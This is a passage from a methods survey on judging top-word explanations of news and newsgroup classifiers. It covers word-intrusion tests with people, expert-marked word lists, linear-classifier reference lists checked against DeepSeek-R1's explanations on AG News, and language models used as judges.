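Here $S$ is the number of people, $i_s$ is the word that person $s$ picks and $\omega$ is the intruder. Chang and colleagues had eight people judge each group of words. In one group from *The New York Times*, which also contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven of the eight picked "taxis". "Taxis" was one of the model's own five words, so the group got a very low score, and the answers also showed which of those words did not fit.

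*Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models* compared three kinds of topic model on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting the words of new articles, but people found its groups of words the hardest to make sense of. Models that fit the data better tended to produce less sensible groups. So a word list can look worse because its model has captured more of the data, which is another reason not to treat an odd list as a sign of error.

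To use the test on AG News, one could split a method's top 25 words for each class at random into five groups of five and add an intruder to each group. Eight people per group would give 160 answers across the four classes. The intruders should come from word counts and be the same for every method, because a method with poor scores would also produce poor intruders. Groups from a count-based list and from an untrained network should be mixed in, unlabelled, so that people can't favour the method under test.

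Two problems would remain. First, if a method's five Sports words were all weekdays, everyone would spot "profit" among them, and the group would get a perfect score even though its words aren't about sports. After finding the intruder, people should therefore also say which of the four classes, if any, the other words belong to. Second, ambiguous words might lower a group's score. Chang and colleagues found slightly lower scores for groups whose words had more dictionary meanings, so a Sci/Tech list with "windows" and "mouse" might also score lower.

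Even with these changes, the test measures plausibility. People who aren't told the topic can't persuade themselves that the words fit it, but a group of words still loses points for including "Reuters", even when the classifier relies on that word.

### Experts and proper names

Names are hard for people to judge. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns before their experiment because people had needed too much general knowledge to find the intruder. Removing them from a top-word list would be a bad idea, since "henry", "Boston" and "Reuters" are the words that revealed shortcuts. In *An Explainable Probabilistic Classifier for Categorical Data Inspired to Quantum Physics* (2021), people marked newsgroup words as relevant, neutral or not relevant to a class. For the baseball group, one kind of explanation produced mainly teams and players. A fan would rate such a list as excellent, but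 someone who has never watched a game would have to mark much of it neutral.

Experts can judge specialised words. For *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018), two physicians and two electrical engineers marked the important words in 100 messages each from the medical and electronics newsgroups. They were told to mark words whose removal would make the topic unrecognisable. The experts were therefore running a deletion test in their heads, using their own judgement instead of the classifier's output.

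Poerner and colleagues used 188 of these lists as a test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), another version of their paper. A method got a hit if its top word was on the expert's list for that message, so its hit rate is precision at $k$ with $k = 1$. They left out the 20% to 27% of messages that the networks had misclassified, because an expert's reasons for the right class can't explain a wrong one. But a network can also classify a message correctly because of a word no expert would list, such as the surname "Kolstad" in the electronics group. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni make the same objection to such lists.

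### A linear classifier as the reference

A linear classifier can supply a reference list that doesn't depend on human expectations, and its word contributions are exact. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used such lists to examine the explanations that a language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for its own answers. The model labelled 7,458 AG News items with 84.7% accuracy. For each item, Patil took the five words that counted most for the linear classifier's chosen class and the five that counted most against it, then measured what share of each group appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

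| DeepSeek-R1's answer | Words for the class | Words against the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| Wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |

Patil concludes that explanations of right answers follow the predictive words more closely, while explanations of wrong answers mention misleading words more often. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, which counts words for or against the class chosen by the linear classifier. If the linear classifier correctly chooses Sci/Tech for an item and DeepSeek-R1 chooses Business, an explanation that cites "profit" is consistent with DeepSeek-R1's answer, but "profit" is scored as a word against Sci/Tech.

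To check that the words mattered to DeepSeek-R1, Patil deleted them. The model's accuracy was 84.75% without the supporting words and 85.37% without an equal number of random words, a difference of 46 items. Deleting the contradicting words raised accuracy to 87.68%. Linear classifiers get about 89% of AG News right, more than DeepSeek-R1 did, so removing every strong word that conflicts with the linear classifier's choice pushes the text towards an answer that is usually correct. This is a simpler explanation for the rise than that the contradicting words had misled the model.

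Patil states that this measures agreement with an outside source of evidence, not faithfulness to the language model. The same caution applies even more to a top-word list, because a linear classifier's weights largely reflect how words are distributed over the classes. Agreement with those weights shows again that the listed words are typical of the class. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that BERT and RoBERTa relied on different clues after training on the same data, so a single linear reference can't match both.

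### Language models as judges

Language models now do some of the rating that used to require crowd workers. According to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), the two usual human tests in topic modelling are rating a group of words on a three-point scale and finding the intruder, the word that doesn't belong. *S2WTM* (2025) gave both tests to a language model, for 20 topics found in 20 Newsgroups, and the paper's own topic model scored best on both. Each topic model had three intruder tests per topic, or 60 answers in total, so a lead of less than about ten percentage points on that test could be luck.

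How well language models agree with people about topical words depends on the texts. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) has a language model write topical words for each document and treats them as correct. On a sample of 200 documents, replacing the model's words with words from people usually changed the results less for 20 Newsgroups than for DBpedia, whose entries are much shorter. AG News items are also short, so the results there would probably change more, as they did for DBpedia.

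Older automatic judges have had similar trouble. They score a group of words by how often the words occur together, using normalised pointwise mutual information. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that these scores matched people's success at finding intruders in *The New York Times* and Wikipedia, but that later research has questioned whether this holds for other collections. It adds that hardly anyone has run the intruder test on specialised texts, largely because human judges are expensive. An automatic substitute for human judges would be most useful on those texts.

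A language model used as a judge may also share the associations of the news classifiers it judges. BERT learned from a large body of text that "coach" and "season" go together, and the judge learned the same from similar text. The judge will therefore accept these words even if an attribution method lists them because their vectors are alike, and not because the trained classifier uses them. The two datasets are also old and public, so the judge may have been trained on them. A language model that was trained on AG News may accept "quickinfo" as a Business word because it occurs in business items, whereas a person would notice something wrong.

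Researchers can measure the first weakness by giving the judge lists whose origin is known, such as lists from an untrained network or from random scores. But if a language model rated only how well the words fit the topic, it would be right to give "team", "season" and "coach" the highest mark for Sports, even if they had been selected by random scores.
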